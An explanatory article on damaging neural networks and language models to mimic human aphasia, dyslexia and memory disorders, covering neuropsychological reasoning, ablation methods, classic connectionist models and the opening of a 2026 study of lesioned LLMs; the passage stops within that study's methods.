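# Damaging language models to study human language and memory disorders

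## What brain damage reveals about function, and how a language model is damaged

Lesioning a language model means deliberately damaging part of it and then testing what it can still do. A language model is a neural network that has learnt from large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Its abilities depend on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. The method comes from neuropsychology, the study of how brain damage changes thinking and behaviour. Researchers compare the damaged model's mistakes with those of people who have aphasia (a language impairment acquired through brain damage), reading disorders, amnesia or dementia. The first such experiments, around 1990, used small networks built for a single task, such as reading words aloud. Researchers began lesioning large language models in the 2020s.

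Some of these researchers want to understand the human disorders, and use networks because they are far easier to experiment on than patients. Others want to understand the networks themselves. Interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain how trained models arrive at their outputs, relies heavily on ablation, which means replacing the output or the weights of one part, so that its own contribution disappears, to see what changes. Neurologists have been drawing similar conclusions from brain damage for over 150 years, and have made many mistakes that interpretability researchers could also make.

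### Reasoning from damage to function

In 1861 the Paris surgeon Paul Broca took charge of a dying man, Louis Victor Leborgne, who had lost his speech at thirty and had since spent 21 years in hospital. The only word Leborgne could produce was "tan". At the autopsy Broca found damage low in the left frontal lobe. A few months later he had a second patient, Lelong, who could say only a few words, among them "yes", "no" and "always", and whose brain was damaged in much the same place. *A historical perspective on the neurobiology of speech and language* (Tremblay and Brambati, 2024) recounts that both men still understood what people said to them. Broca concluded that this patch of cortex turns words into a plan for speaking them. In 1874 the German physician Carl Wernicke described patients who talked freely but understood little. He traced their condition to the temporal lobe and proposed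 that a bundle of fibres joins the two sites. In 1885 Ludwig Lichtheim added a centre for concepts and worked out which disorder should follow if any one centre or connection failed. Most of the names clinicians still use for types of aphasia go back to his diagram of these centres and connections.

If damage to part of the brain abolishes an ability, the ability needed something there. Brain scans of healthy people cannot establish this, because a region may be active during a task without being necessary for it. But the loss does not by itself show that the ability happens in the damaged region. A healthy region can stop working because the region that supplies its input has died, and two healthy regions can fail together because the fibres connecting them have been lost. In *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M*, Thiebaut de Schotten, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2015) laid scans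 of Leborgne's preserved brain over a map of nerve fibres drawn from 129 healthy adults. His lesion had cut connections running to areas well away from the damage. Ablating part of a language model creates the same ambiguity, since every part downstream receives altered input.

When a patient fails task A but manages task B, neuropsychologists call it a single dissociation. This is weak evidence that the tasks use different machinery, because one task may simply demand more than the other, and any general loss of capacity will then impair the harder task first (Damasceno, 2010, *Methodological issues and controversies in research on cognitive disorders*). In a double dissociation, one patient is impaired on A and spared on B, while another is impaired on B and spared on A. Difficulty alone cannot easily explain both patterns. Hans-Lukas Teuber gave the idea its first clear working definition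 in 1955, according to *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research* (Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2003), which also warns that different degrees of loss in one shared resource can convincingly mimic a double dissociation.

In the 1960s psychologists disagreed over whether holding a telephone number in mind for a few seconds and remembering last week use one memory store or two. Amnesic patients had normal short-term memory and very poor long-term memory. *Developing the Concept of Working Memory* describes how other researchers then found the opposite pattern in patients with left-hemisphere damage, who could repeat only about two digits but learnt new facts perfectly well. Some critics replied that these patients' underlying problem was processing words. In response, *A double dissociation between memory span and word processing among neurological patients* reports nine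 patients with poor spans but largely intact word processing, and one, HS, who struggled with single words yet repeated sequences of them better than the nine did. Neuropsychologists often respond to a dissociation in this way, by looking for a patient who contradicts it.

Single patients are also idiosyncratic, and a group average may describe nobody in the group. Lesion-symptom mapping, the modern compromise, statistically links the site of damage to deficits across many patients. *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research* (Moore, Demeyere and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure. Researchers trace each patient's lesion on a brain scan and fit all the scans to a common template made of small cubes, or voxels. For each voxel, they compare the test scores of patients whose lesion covers it with the scores of those whose lesion does not, usually with a t-test. After correcting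 for lesion size and the number of comparisons, they map the voxels where damage is still significantly associated with the deficit.

Yeaton, Fahey and colleagues studied grammar in *Distinct Patterns of Syntactic Errors Doubly Dissociate in Chronic Poststroke Aphasia* (2026), using a newer variant of the method that analyzes all the voxels together instead of testing each one separately. They had 79 stroke survivors retell the story of Cinderella and coded every utterance. Some errors simplified the sentence, as in "And he meet the prince at party", while others garbled its structure, as in "she was for everything she was goings something". The errors showed a double dissociation between lesion sites, with the first kind associated with frontal damage and the second with damage further back, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet.

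Strokes limit what the method can show because they follow the blood supply. Voxels that share an artery tend to be damaged together, so it is hard to tell statistically which of them matters for the deficit. Moore and colleagues note that this biases results towards the trunks of the vessels. A region that no stroke in the sample damaged stays blank on the map. If a deficit appears only after damage to two regions at once, each patient with damage to just one of them counts as evidence against that region. Walker, Kurteff and colleagues (2026) designed a new procedure in *Critical‐Network Lesion‐Symptom Mapping* partly because analysts' decisions also often affect the map when they shouldn't.

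Gibson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2024), in *The Aphasia Recovery Cohort, an open-source chronic stroke repository*, released scans and test scores from 230 stroke survivors and used simple statistical models to predict how severe each person's aphasia was. The models did about as well using the total volume of the lesion as using the damage to each region separately. Gibson and colleagues attribute this partly to the simplicity of the models and the modest sample. Still, lesion size also matters when damaging a network, because removing more will usually make performance worse wherever the damage is. A claim about location therefore needs a comparison with equal damage elsewhere.

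### The disorders

Aphasia follows roughly a quarter to a half of all strokes, according to *Aphasia*, a reference page from the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association. It can affect speaking, writing, listening and reading. Nearly everyone with aphasia has some anomia, or trouble finding words. People may also swap sounds ("wishdasher" for "dishwasher"), swap words ("bird" for "chicken"), or invent words that listeners don't recognise.

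Two types of aphasia matter most for the work on language models. In Broca's aphasia, speech takes effort and its grammar is reduced, often with small function words missing, while comprehension is relatively spared. In Wernicke's aphasia, speech flows at a normal rate but makes little sense, and comprehension is poor. The table lists these with the other common types and gives the number of people in each group in the cohort that Gibson and colleagues released.

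| Type | Speech | Comprehension | Repetition | People (of 230) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broca's | Effortful, short, grammatically reduced | Relatively spared | Impaired | 85 |
| Anomic | Fluent, with gaps where words should be | Good | Good | 62 |
| Conduction | Fluent, with many sound errors | Good | Impaired | 26 |
| Global | Very little | Poor | Impaired | 14 |
| Wernicke's | Fluent, makes little sense | Poor | Impaired | 7 |
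| Transcortical motor | Slow to start, sparse | Relatively good | Preserved | 4 |

Another 31 people in the cohort had no diagnosable aphasia by the time of testing. Like other such samples, the cohort included few people with Wernicke's aphasia (Yeaton and colleagues had five among their 79), so comparisons between damaged models and this type can rest on few people. The types are also less clear-cut than they look in a table. ASHA cautions clinicians that a person may not fit any one type, and that their aphasia can change during recovery.

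Acquired dyslexia, or alexia, is a loss of reading ability after brain damage in someone who used to read normally. People with surface dyslexia can read regular words and made-up words but struggle with exceptions, so they may pronounce "pint" to rhyme with "mint". People with phonological dyslexia can read familiar words but fail on made-up ones. People with deep dyslexia may read "apricot" as "peach", a word related in meaning but not in spelling or sound. Developmental dyslexia is a difficulty in learning to read that doesn't result from injury. A network damaged after normal training is a natural analogue of acquired dyslexia and a looser one of developmental dyslexia.

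The classic case of amnesia is Henry Molaison, known as H.M. A surgeon removed tissue from the inner part of both his temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, to control his epilepsy. His seizures eased, but he could hold new information for only about thirty seconds and remembered almost nothing that happened to him after the surgery. Damage to this region, the medial temporal lobe, typically prevents people from forming new memories of facts and events but leaves language, reasoning and much of their older knowledge intact.

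Semantic dementia shows nearly the opposite pattern. This degenerative disease destroys tissue at the front of the temporal lobes over years, and patients lose their knowledge of what words and things mean. A patient may first call a zebra a horse, later call it an animal, and eventually ask what it is. Speech stays fluent and grammatical for a long time, and memory for recent events is comparatively well preserved.

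### Tests that patients and models both take

The Western Aphasia Battery, now in a revised edition (WAB-R), is the best-known aphasia test in the United States. An examiner scores four things. The patient answers questions and describes a picture (spontaneous speech), then answers yes-or-no questions, points to objects and follows instructions (comprehension), repeats words and phrases (repetition), and names objects and finishes sentences (naming). Speech carries 20 points and the other three carry 10 each, as *Functional Disconnections of the Pre‐Supplementary Motor Area in Patients With Post‐Stroke Aphasia* lays out, and doubling the sum gives the Aphasia Quotient:

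AQ = 2 × (speech + comprehension + repetition + naming)

A perfect score is 100, and 93.8 or above counts as normal. *A feasibility randomised waitlist-controlled trial of a personalised multi-level language treatment* classes lower scores as mild from 76 up, moderate from 51 to 75, severe from 26 to 50, and very severe below that. Speech makes up two fifths of the total and comprehension only one fifth, so the quotient mostly measures talking.

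A text-only model cannot do test items such as pointing at a comb. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore kept the items that have a text equivalent and rescaled each part to its usual maximum. This is sensible, but it means that a model and a patient who both score 80 have answered different sets of questions.

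In the Philadelphia Naming Test, patients name 175 pictures and researchers classify their mistakes. For a picture of a cat, "dog" is a semantic error, related only in meaning, and "mat" is a formal error, a real word related only in sound. "Rat" is a mixed error because it is related in both. Patients may also say a non-word or an unrelated word, or give no answer. The proportions of each kind of response form an error profile, which can distinguish two people who name the same number of pictures correctly. Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, gave the pictures to a model that accepts images and classified its answers and the patients' answers with the same scheme. They merged formal errors and non-words into one "phonemic" class, so their categories do not exactly match those of older naming studies.

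AphasiaBank is a collection of recorded and transcribed speech from people with aphasia and from healthy controls. It contains conversations, answers to questions and stories, including retellings of Cinderella. Some researchers use it for comparison. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) scored 6,000 AphasiaBank productions and compared the results with those of damaged models. Others use it as training material. Wang and colleagues trained on 313 samples of Broca's aphasia and 63 of Wernicke's to find the parts of a model most involved in imitating each. Both approaches give the model only transcripts, which poorly capture the strain and long pauses that help make Broca's aphasia recognisable.

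### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. In the model that Fridriksson and colleagues damaged, each list has 5,120 numbers and passes through 40 layers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back to it. This running total is called the residual stream. Because layers add to it rather than replacing it, information can travel past a damaged layer. This is one reason a model may lose an entire layer and still write tolerable English.

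A layer contains two kinds of components. One kind, the attention head, moves information between positions in the text using four matrices, or grids of weights. The query and key matrices determine which tokens the head draws information from. The query matrix turns the current token's list into a kind of search request, and the key matrix turns every earlier token's list into a label. The better a label matches the request, the larger the share of attention that token receives, and the shares add up to one. The value and output matrices determine what information the head moves. The value matrix extracts information from each token's list, the head mixes this information in proportion to the tokens' shares, and the output matrix writes the mixture into the residual stream.

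The feed-forward layer processes each position separately. In most recent models it has three matrices: "up" expands the token's list of numbers into a longer one, "gate" scales each entry of the longer list, and "down" compresses the result and writes it to the residual stream. A unit is one entry in such a list, or the weights tied to it. Units are the closest thing a transformer has to single neurons, though the resemblance is loose.

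Some models replace the single feed-forward layer with many parallel ones, called experts, and add a small router that picks a few of them for each token. OLMoE, which Wang and colleagues lesioned, has 64 experts in each of its 16 layers and uses 8 per layer for each token. Experts are attractive targets for lesioning because the model's design already separates them, whereas a researcher who groups units in an ordinary feed-forward layer has to decide where each group ends.

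### Ways to damage it

In an invented example, one unit's output usually falls between 7 and 9, with an average of 8. A unit in the next layer has learnt to subtract 8 from that output, so it normally works with values between −1 and 1.

Zero ablation sets the first unit's output to 0. The next unit then receives −8, a value it never met in training, so its response reflects the unfamiliar input as much as the missing information. Mean ablation sets the output to its mean, 8. The next unit then receives 0, which is an ordinary value, and loses only the variation between inputs. Resample ablation replaces the unit's value with one from a run on other text, such as 8.6 where the true value was 7.3, so every number stays realistic but the information is wrong.

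None of these choices is correct in general, and the choice can change an experiment's result considerably. Setting the unit to zero seems closest to a stroke, which silences tissue, and it removes everything the unit supplied, including the constant 8. The mean or a resampled value is better suited to studying what the unit conveys about a particular sentence. However, if a unit is nearly always at 0 or 16, it hardly ever takes its average value of 8. A resampled value, meanwhile, may not fit the rest of the model's activity.

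Other methods damage the weights and leave the outputs to follow. Roll and colleagues used random weight masks. They chose one matrix in one layer and set each of its weights to zero with probability s, the severity, at levels of 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent:

W̃ = W ⊙ M, where each entry of M is 1 with probability 1 − s and otherwise 0

W is the original matrix and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The surviving weights keep their original values instead of being enlarged to make up for the loss, so a mask weakens the signal as well as scrambling it. If the invented unit only added up its weighted inputs, deleting half its weights would leave an average output of about 4 over many random masks.

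The effect of a full mask depends on which matrix it sets to zero. Setting an attention head's value or output matrix to zero removes the head's contribution. If the query or key matrix is zero, the head still contributes, but it attends evenly to all earlier tokens because they all match equally well. In the feed-forward layer, setting the up, gate or down matrix to zero makes the layer's output zero, so the effects of damaging these three matrices can differ only when the damage is partial.

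Roll and colleagues concede that such damage can push a model into states unlike any encountered in training, and they describe their results as a stress test rather than a measure of what each part normally does. They got similar results when they set weights to their average instead of zero. This is only partly reassuring, because averaging a matrix's weights is different from mean ablation, which replaces a unit's output with its average output.

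Fridriksson and colleagues used multiplicative weight noise, which deletes nothing. They picked a layer and a share of its weights, and changed each chosen weight w to

w′ = w × (1 + ε), where ε is a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

This rule changes large weights a lot and small ones barely at all. At σ = 0.1, a typical weight shifts by less than a tenth of its size. At σ = 1, about one in six weights changes sign, and at 1.9, a level that appears among their examples, nearly one in three does. Wang and colleagues used a harsher method on some of their targets, replacing the weights with random values like those a network has before training. The damaged part still produces output, but the output is meaningless. They argue that this suits real injuries in which tissue stays alive but works badly.

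### Models as model organisms

Biologists call a species a model organism when they study it intensively because it is convenient, in the hope that what they learn will hold for others. Fruit flies breed in about ten days. Mice of one inbred strain are nearly identical genetically, so a researcher can alter one gene and compare like with like. (In AI safety the phrase has a second sense, a model that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour.)

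Researchers have more control over lesions in a network than in a patient. They can damage a network exactly, as often as they like, and then undo the damage by reloading the saved weights. A patient has one lesion, in a location determined by the blood vessels, and the brain has often had years to reorganise before anyone tests it. Researchers rarely have a patient's score from before the stroke, but they can compare a damaged network with the intact one. They can also study many more lesions in networks. Roll and colleagues made 2,528, more than ten times the number of people in the cohort of Gibson and colleagues, and can recreate any that a reviewer doubts.

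Besides being convenient to study, mice share ancestry with humans, and with it most of their genes and the basic plan of their brains, which gives researchers some reason to expect that a finding in mice will carry over to humans. A transformer shares no ancestry with humans, so any likeness between its failures and theirs must come from the human-written text it learnt from, the demands of language itself, or chance.

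## Damage to small networks built to model reading and naming disorders

People with deep dyslexia, who may read "river" as "ocean", almost always also confuse words that look alike ("sandals" for "scandal") or that are close in both looks and meaning ("skirt" for "shirt"). Most find abstract words harder to read than concrete ones. This combination puzzled neuropsychologists, as Plaut and Shallice (1993) explain in *Deep dyslexia*. A word's spelling has almost nothing to do with its meaning, so most theorists, working with box-and-arrow diagrams, had to assume one injury for the visual errors and another for the semantic ones, which made it hard to explain why nearly every patient made both. In 1991 Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice showed that a single injury could be enough, by damaging a network they had trained to turn printed words into meanings.

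### One injury, several kinds of error

The network learned 40 words of three or four letters, each naming an animal, food, body part, or indoor or outdoor object. Its 28 letter units fed 40 intermediate units, which fed 68 meaning units. Each meaning unit stood for a feature the researchers had written by hand, such as "found on farms" or "made of wood", and a typical word switched on about 15 of them. The meaning units also exchanged signals with 60 "clean-up" units, so the network could revise its first output over several rounds. Training adjusted about 3,300 connections until every word produced the right features.

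This loop gave the network attractors. The activity of the 68 meaning units at any moment is a point in a space with 68 dimensions. An attractor is a point where the activity settles if it starts nearby, and its basin is the region of starting points that lead there. In this network, each of the 40 meanings was an attractor. The letters of "cat" put the activity near the meaning of cat, and the loop then moved it to that meaning.

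"Cat" and "cot" share two letters, so the network's activity starts from similar points for both words, although one is an animal and the other is furniture. Training has to shape the two basins so that each starting point falls on the correct side of the boundary. Damage to the clean-up loop moves the boundaries. The starting point for "cat" may then lie in the basin of "cot", and the network makes a visual error even though the part that processes letters is intact. Damage nearer the letters moves the starting point instead, sometimes into the basin of a word with a similar meaning, such as "dog".

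Hinton and Shallice removed units, removed connections or added noise to the weights, then ran all 40 words through the damaged network. They accepted an output as a response only if it closely matched one word's features and matched no other word nearly as well. They counted anything else as an omission. An error was visual if the response and the correct word shared a letter, semantic if they belonged to the same category, and mixed if both were true. Damage at every site except the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units produced all three kinds of error more often than random guessing would. Those connections were also the hardest to disrupt.

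Plaut and Shallice then checked whether the result depended on that design. They built five networks with different layouts and lesioned each main set of connections 20 times at each of nine severities. The table gives the results for the layout closest to the original, averaged over lesions that left 15 to 85 per cent of words correct.

| Damaged connections | Errors per 100 trials | Visual | Mixed | Semantic | Unrelated |
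|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to intermediate units | 7.3 | 46.7% | 14.9% | 16.9% | 21.5% |
| Intermediate to meaning units | 3.7 | 29.8% | 16.8% | 36.5% | 16.8% |
| Clean-up to meaning units | 0.3 | 0% | 35.7% | 50.0% | 14.3% |
| (Random guessing) | – | 29.9% | 6.2% | 11.8% | 52.2% |

Random guesses often count as "visual" errors because many short words share a letter, but more than half are unrelated to the target. After damage next to the meaning units, about 30 per cent of errors were still visual and only 17 per cent were unrelated, so spelling still influenced the mistakes. The clean-up lesions caused too few errors to support a firm conclusion. Damage earlier in the network favoured visual errors and later damage favoured semantic ones, which may help explain why patients differ. One patient, PW, made about four times as many semantic errors as visual ones, while another, KF,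 made roughly 14 times as many visual errors as semantic ones.

The networks also gave wrong words, rather than no answer, less often than patients did. Among seven patients, wrong words made up between 25 and 95 per cent of failures to read a word, with a median of 59 per cent. Only one of the 19 lesion types that Plaut and Shallice compared exceeded 30 per cent. They attribute the difference to incidental choices such as the strictness of the scoring and the small number of competing words. This is plausible, but the networks still reproduce which errors occur much better than how often they occur.

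The role of attractors is also less certain than it first seemed. Plaut and Shallice supported it with a network that did its clean-up before the meaning units, in which damage after the clean-up produced omissions and hardly any wrong words. But later simulations produced the mixture of visual and semantic errors in a feed-forward network, which has no loops and so cannot settle into attractors. Similarity among inputs, similarity among meanings and a damaged mapping between the two may be enough to cause these errors. Whatever the mechanism, it probably isn't specific to damage. *Attractor dynamics in word recognition* reports that both healthy people and an intact attractor network make visual and semantic errors when the words they are given are degraded.

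After one lesion, to the connections from the clean-up units to the meaning units, Hinton and Shallice's network still got 75 per cent of food words right but no more than 34 per cent of any other category. A neuropsychologist who saw this pattern in a patient might well infer that the brain has a separate system for food. But the effect did not appear when Hinton and Shallice made the same lesion in a second copy of the network, trained from different random starting weights.

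### A double dissociation between abstract and concrete words

Most people with deep dyslexia read concrete words better than abstract ones, but a patient known as CAV read 55 per cent of abstract words and only 36 per cent of concrete ones. These opposite patterns would usually count as a double dissociation, and some neuropsychologists concluded that the brain stores the meanings of concrete and abstract words in different places.

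Plaut and Shallice trained a new network on 20 pairs of words that differed by one letter, such as "rope" and "role" or "flea" and "plea". They assumed that concrete words have richer meanings, and gave them 18.2 features each on average, against 4.7 for abstract words. This time a second network turned the meanings into speech sounds, which removed the need for a scoring rule based on meaning. They made 50 lesions at each site and severity. These are some of the results:

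| Damaged connections | Share removed | Concrete words correct | Abstract words correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to intermediate units | 20% | 52.7% | 25.4% |
| Intermediate to meaning units | 10% | 54.8% | 26.6% |
| Meaning to clean-up units | 70% | 28.4% | 42.7% |
| Clean-up to meaning units | 70% | 12.2% | 21.6% |

The first two rows show the effects of damage to the direct pathway from print to meaning, which resemble ordinary deep dyslexia. The last two show the effects of severe damage to the clean-up loop, which resemble CAV. Milder damage to the loop affected both kinds of word about equally. Concrete words have many features the loop can use, so it can often repair them when the direct pathway is faulty. Abstract words have few such features and depend more on the direct pathway, so the network can still read many of them when the loop is largely gone.

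In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) used a network of this kind to challenge the assumption that the mind consists of self-contained modules with one function each. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that standard neuropsychological reasoning would take the network's double dissociation between abstract and concrete words as evidence of a separate module for each type. The network has no such modules. Its two pathways perform different functions, but both help to process every word.

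The double dissociation is still informative. The two pathways were separate, and Plaut and Shallice acknowledge that they assumed a corresponding anatomical separation in the brain. Someone who inferred from the results that the network had two separable parts would have been correct, but would have misidentified the parts' functions.

Other results cast doubt on the method. When Plaut looked at individual lesions instead of averages, he found that random damage to a single pathway could produce either deficit. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes apparent double dissociations in a network with only one route and one mechanism. Random lesions affect two abilities by slightly different amounts, the differences form a bell curve, and the cases at its two ends look like opposite disorders. Neuropsychologists are especially likely to notice and publish such cases. CAV is a single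 patient, and is therefore hard to distinguish from a chance case at one end of the curve.

### Naming a picture in two steps

Naming runs in the other direction, from meaning to sound. The most influential damaged model of it is one that nobody trained. Gary Dell and colleagues, who published it in 1997, set its connections by hand. It has a layer of semantic features, a layer of words and a layer of speech sounds, with connections running both ways between neighbouring layers. In the first step, the features of the pictured object become active, activation spreads, and the model selects the most active word. In the second, that word gets a fresh boost and the model selects the most active sounds. At each moment the activation a of unit j is

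a_j(new) = (1 − q) × a_j(old) + Σ w_ij × a_i(old) + noise

q is the rate at which activation decays, and w_ij is the strength of the connection from unit i to unit j. In the 1997 version, brain damage was simulated by weakening every connection equally, making activation decay faster, or both. In 2000 Foygel and Dell replaced this with two separate kinds of damage. One lowers s, the strength of the connections between features and words, and the other lowers p, the strength of those between words and sounds. To model a patient, researchers search for the values of s and p that best reproduce the patient's error profile on a test such as the Philadelphia Naming Test.

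A simplified example shows why the two kinds of damage produce different profiles. It ignores decay and feedback and lets activation spread only once per step. Suppose "cat" has ten features, each with an activation of 10, and "dog" shares three of them. With s at 0.1, "cat" receives 10, "dog" receives 3, and an unrelated word such as "pen" receives 0. If each word also gets random noise with a standard deviation of 1, "cat" practically always has the highest activation.

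When s falls to 0.02, "cat" receives 2, "dog" 0.6 and "pen" still 0. The noise is as large as before, so when only two words are compared, "dog" scores higher than "cat" about one time in six, and "pen" scores higher than "cat" about one time in thirteen. The model makes more errors of both kinds, but mostly semantic ones.

If s stays at 0.1 and p falls to 0.02, the model nearly always selects the right word but sometimes gets its sounds wrong. If the boost raises "cat" to 100, each of its three sounds receives 2 instead of 10, while a competing sound receives 0. With one competitor for each sound and the same noise as before, at least one sound is wrong in about 22 per cent of attempts. The result may be a non-word such as "gat" or, by chance, a real word such as "mat".

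The full model also has feedback from sounds to words. "Mat" gets some activation during the first step because it shares sounds with "cat", so lowering s produces some formal errors as well. "Rat" gets activation from both its meaning and its sound, so mixed errors are more common than they would be if meaning and sound acted independently.

### Networks laid out like a brain

In 2011 Taiji Ueno and colleagues built "Lichtheim 2", an updated version of Lichtheim's diagram. Unlike the previous two models, it assigns its parts to regions of the brain. It has two routes from hearing to speech. The dorsal route, which runs through the lower parietal lobe, maps sounds to the movements of speech. The ventral route runs through the front of the temporal lobe, which neurologists associate with meaning. The researchers trained the whole network to repeat, understand and produce Japanese words. Ueno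 and Lambon Ralph (2013) report in *The roles of the "ventral" semantic and "dorsal" pathways in conduite d'approche* that the dorsal route became more important for processing sounds and the ventral route for tasks involving meaning.

The researchers cut 20 per cent of the connections from the parietal layer to the speech layer and added noise to the parietal units. The network then had trouble repeating words, as in conduction aphasia. People with conduction aphasia often make several attempts at a word, getting closer each time, which is called *conduite d'approche*. To test whether the network would do this, the researchers briefly retrained the damaged network on a task that required it to repeat some words twice. When its first attempt at a real word was wrong, its second was right about 25 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent in patients. It corrected itself much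 less often with made-up words. Further damage to the ventral route reduced self-correction, more for real words than for made-up ones. This supports the old idea that people use a word's meaning to repair its sound.

Chang and Lambon Ralph (2020), in *A unified neurocomputational bilateral model of spoken language production in healthy participants*, used a network with two hemispheres to study recovery. They wanted to explain why lasting aphasia usually follows damage to the left hemisphere only, even though healthy people use both in many language tasks. In the patient data they tried to match, repetition was impaired in 151 of 307 people with a left-sided stroke and 5 of 93 with a right-sided one.

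Chang and Lambon Ralph's network had two parallel pathways, with 60 units in each left-hand layer and 30 in each right-hand one. They trained 20 copies to repeat 200 short words, damaged one side of each, and then retrained each copy for 100,000 word presentations to imitate recovery. Disabling half the units in the first left-hand layer and adding noise to that layer's connections reduced repetition accuracy almost to zero, and it recovered only partly. The same damage on the right caused a brief drop. Damage to less than about 35 per cent of the left-hand layer did little lasting harm, but retraining could not make up for greater damage. The model recovered from right-sided damage better than patients do, and Chang and Lambon Ralph suspect that they made its right side too weak.

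They also used the model to test an old explanation of recovery, which holds that the left hemisphere normally suppresses the right and releases it when injured. They added connections between the two sides and let training determine the weights. The connections did not all become inhibitory, and recovery looked much the same as before. When they forced the connections to be inhibitory, training pushed nearly all of them towards zero. This shows that the pattern of recovery can arise without suppression, but it doesn't rule out suppression in real brains, whose connections between hemispheres are far more complicated.

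After moderate damage to the left side of Chang and Lambon Ralph's network, activity on the right rose quickly while accuracy hardly changed, and accuracy improved only later. They also measured how closely the differences between the network's internal patterns for different words matched the differences between the correct outputs. In the damaged layer, this match correlated with accuracy at 0.81, while the overall level of activity coming from the left pathway correlated at −0.20. A part of the network could therefore be highly active without contributing much to recovery, which bears on how researchers interpret brain scans.

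### A full-sized vocabulary

Tests that use only three-phoneme words cannot show whether a damaged network makes more errors on long words than on short ones. In *A Neural Model for Word Repetition*, Dager, Sobczyk and colleagues (2025) trained a recurrent network on the 30,000 most common English words. The network processes a word one sound at a time, with one part taking in the sounds and another reproducing them. After training, it correctly repeated every real word and 97 per cent of the made-up words in the test.

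Many neuropsychologists think that people repeat familiar words by a lexical route, which retrieves a stored form, and unfamiliar ones by a sublexical route, which converts the sounds piece by piece. Dager and colleagues tested whether the network would develop both routes through training, without having either built in. They set each hidden unit's output to zero, one unit at a time, and tested each of the 128 "patients" this produced on 800 real and 400 made-up words. If the network had developed two routes, some ablations might have mainly impaired performance on real words and others mainly on made-up ones.

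The ablations did not produce a double dissociation. Most caused errors on fewer than 20 per cent of words and affected real and made-up words similarly. Where the effects differed, made-up words were always affected more, which is at most a single dissociation. Difficulty alone could explain this, since made-up words were already slightly harder for the intact network. The network could still have two routes, each spread over many units with enough redundancy that losing one unit makes little difference. In that case, only removing whole groups of units would reveal the routes.

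One unit, number 49, was an exception to the general robustness. Without it, the network failed on up to 80 per cent of both kinds of word and did worst on long words. Dager and colleagues examined the errors and found that the network produced the beginning of each word and then ended the sequence too early. The overall scores would not have revealed this, and the length effect could be mistaken for a loss of short-term memory, which in people also affects long words more.

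### The price of building the theory in

The older, small models have an advantage over general-purpose networks because their builders know what every part is for. Plaut and Shallice could explain why damage to the part that processes meaning causes visual errors, then test the explanation by changing the network's layout. Ueno and Lambon Ralph could predict where a second lesion would reduce self-correction. A researcher who ablates a unit in a general-purpose network usually has no such prediction to test.

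One limitation of these networks is their small vocabularies. Plaut and Shallice, who used 40-word vocabularies, argue that a longer list should produce the same mixture of errors, because spelling doesn't predict meaning and the network would still have no general rule to learn. But they admit that they could not study word frequency or parts of speech, both of which affect patients' reading.

Another drawback is that the researchers decide which words resemble each other. Plaut and Shallice concede that Hinton and Shallice chose their features more for computational convenience than on evidence about people. *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* (Guest, Caso and Cooper, 2020) shows how much such choices can affect the results. Guest and colleagues re-created a well-known network of word meaning, of a type also used to model semantic dementia. In the original work, adding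 noise to the weights had impaired the naming of animals more than the naming of man-made objects, while cutting connections had impaired both. Guest and colleagues reproduced this with the original training items. When they trained the network on items from an earlier study by some of the same researchers, cutting connections impaired man-made objects more than animals, because the statistics of the hand-made items determined which category suffered.

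Guest and colleagues also point out that the 2011 two-route model was damaged in two ways at once: cutting connections, to represent damage to the brain's wiring, and adding noise, to represent damage to its cells. Its builders did not check whether their results depended on combining the two.

The most serious criticism of these models is that they are circular. Dell's model has a step for choosing words and a step for choosing sounds because Dell and colleagues believed that speakers have both. Fitting a low value of s to a patient's errors describes the patient in the theory's terms, but it doesn't compare the theory with a model that lacks the two steps. Chang and Lambon Ralph gave the left side of their model twice as many units as the right, and left-sided damage then did more lasting harm. Concrete words withstood damage to the direct pathway because Plaut and Shallice had given them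 nearly four times as many features as abstract words. These simulations show that an assumption is enough to produce a symptom, but not that the assumption is true of people.

The charge of circularity has limits, because some of the results were not designed into the networks. The patient GR once read "sympathy" as "orchestra", presumably through "symphony". Neuropsychologists had attributed such errors to two separate impairments. Plaut and Shallice's network made the same kind of error after a single lesion, turning "plan" into "tart" through "flan", and they had not set out to produce it. Results like this are better evidence for a model than a close fit to data its builders already had, but they seem uncommon. *Computational Models for Bilingual Aphasia* (Chen, Cao and Cheng, 2026) reviewed 42 publications and found that most only fitted patients' behaviour and did not use lesions to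 test a hypothesis. Some researchers now hope to avoid the circularity by damaging language models that were not designed to model aphasia.

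## Systematic damage scored for every aphasia symptom

In May 2026 Roll and colleagues damaged five general-purpose language models one part at a time and checked all the outputs for the same list of aphasia symptoms. They kept every result, whether or not it looked like a known syndrome. Searching only for damage that makes a model write like someone with Broca's aphasia might well succeed, but it would reveal little about what damage usually does. Nobody had designed these models to imitate aphasia, so the study also avoids the circularity of the older, hand-built networks.

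### The lesions

The five models have about one billion parameters each, which is small by current standards. They are the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2, and the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3. A base model has only learnt to predict text, and instruction tuning trains it further to follow requests.

Each lesion damaged one of seven weight matrices in one layer: the query, key, value or output matrix of attention, or the gate, up or down matrix of the feed-forward network. The researchers used the random masks described earlier, at all four severities from 25 to 100 per cent. They drew one mask for each partial lesion and restored the weights before the next lesion.

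After each of the 2,528 lesions, the model answered the same 20 prompts, with at most 80 tokens per answer. It used greedy decoding, always choosing the most probable next token. This produced 112,426 scored outputs. Removing duplicates from the same lesion and prompt left 44,527 for the main comparisons between lesions.

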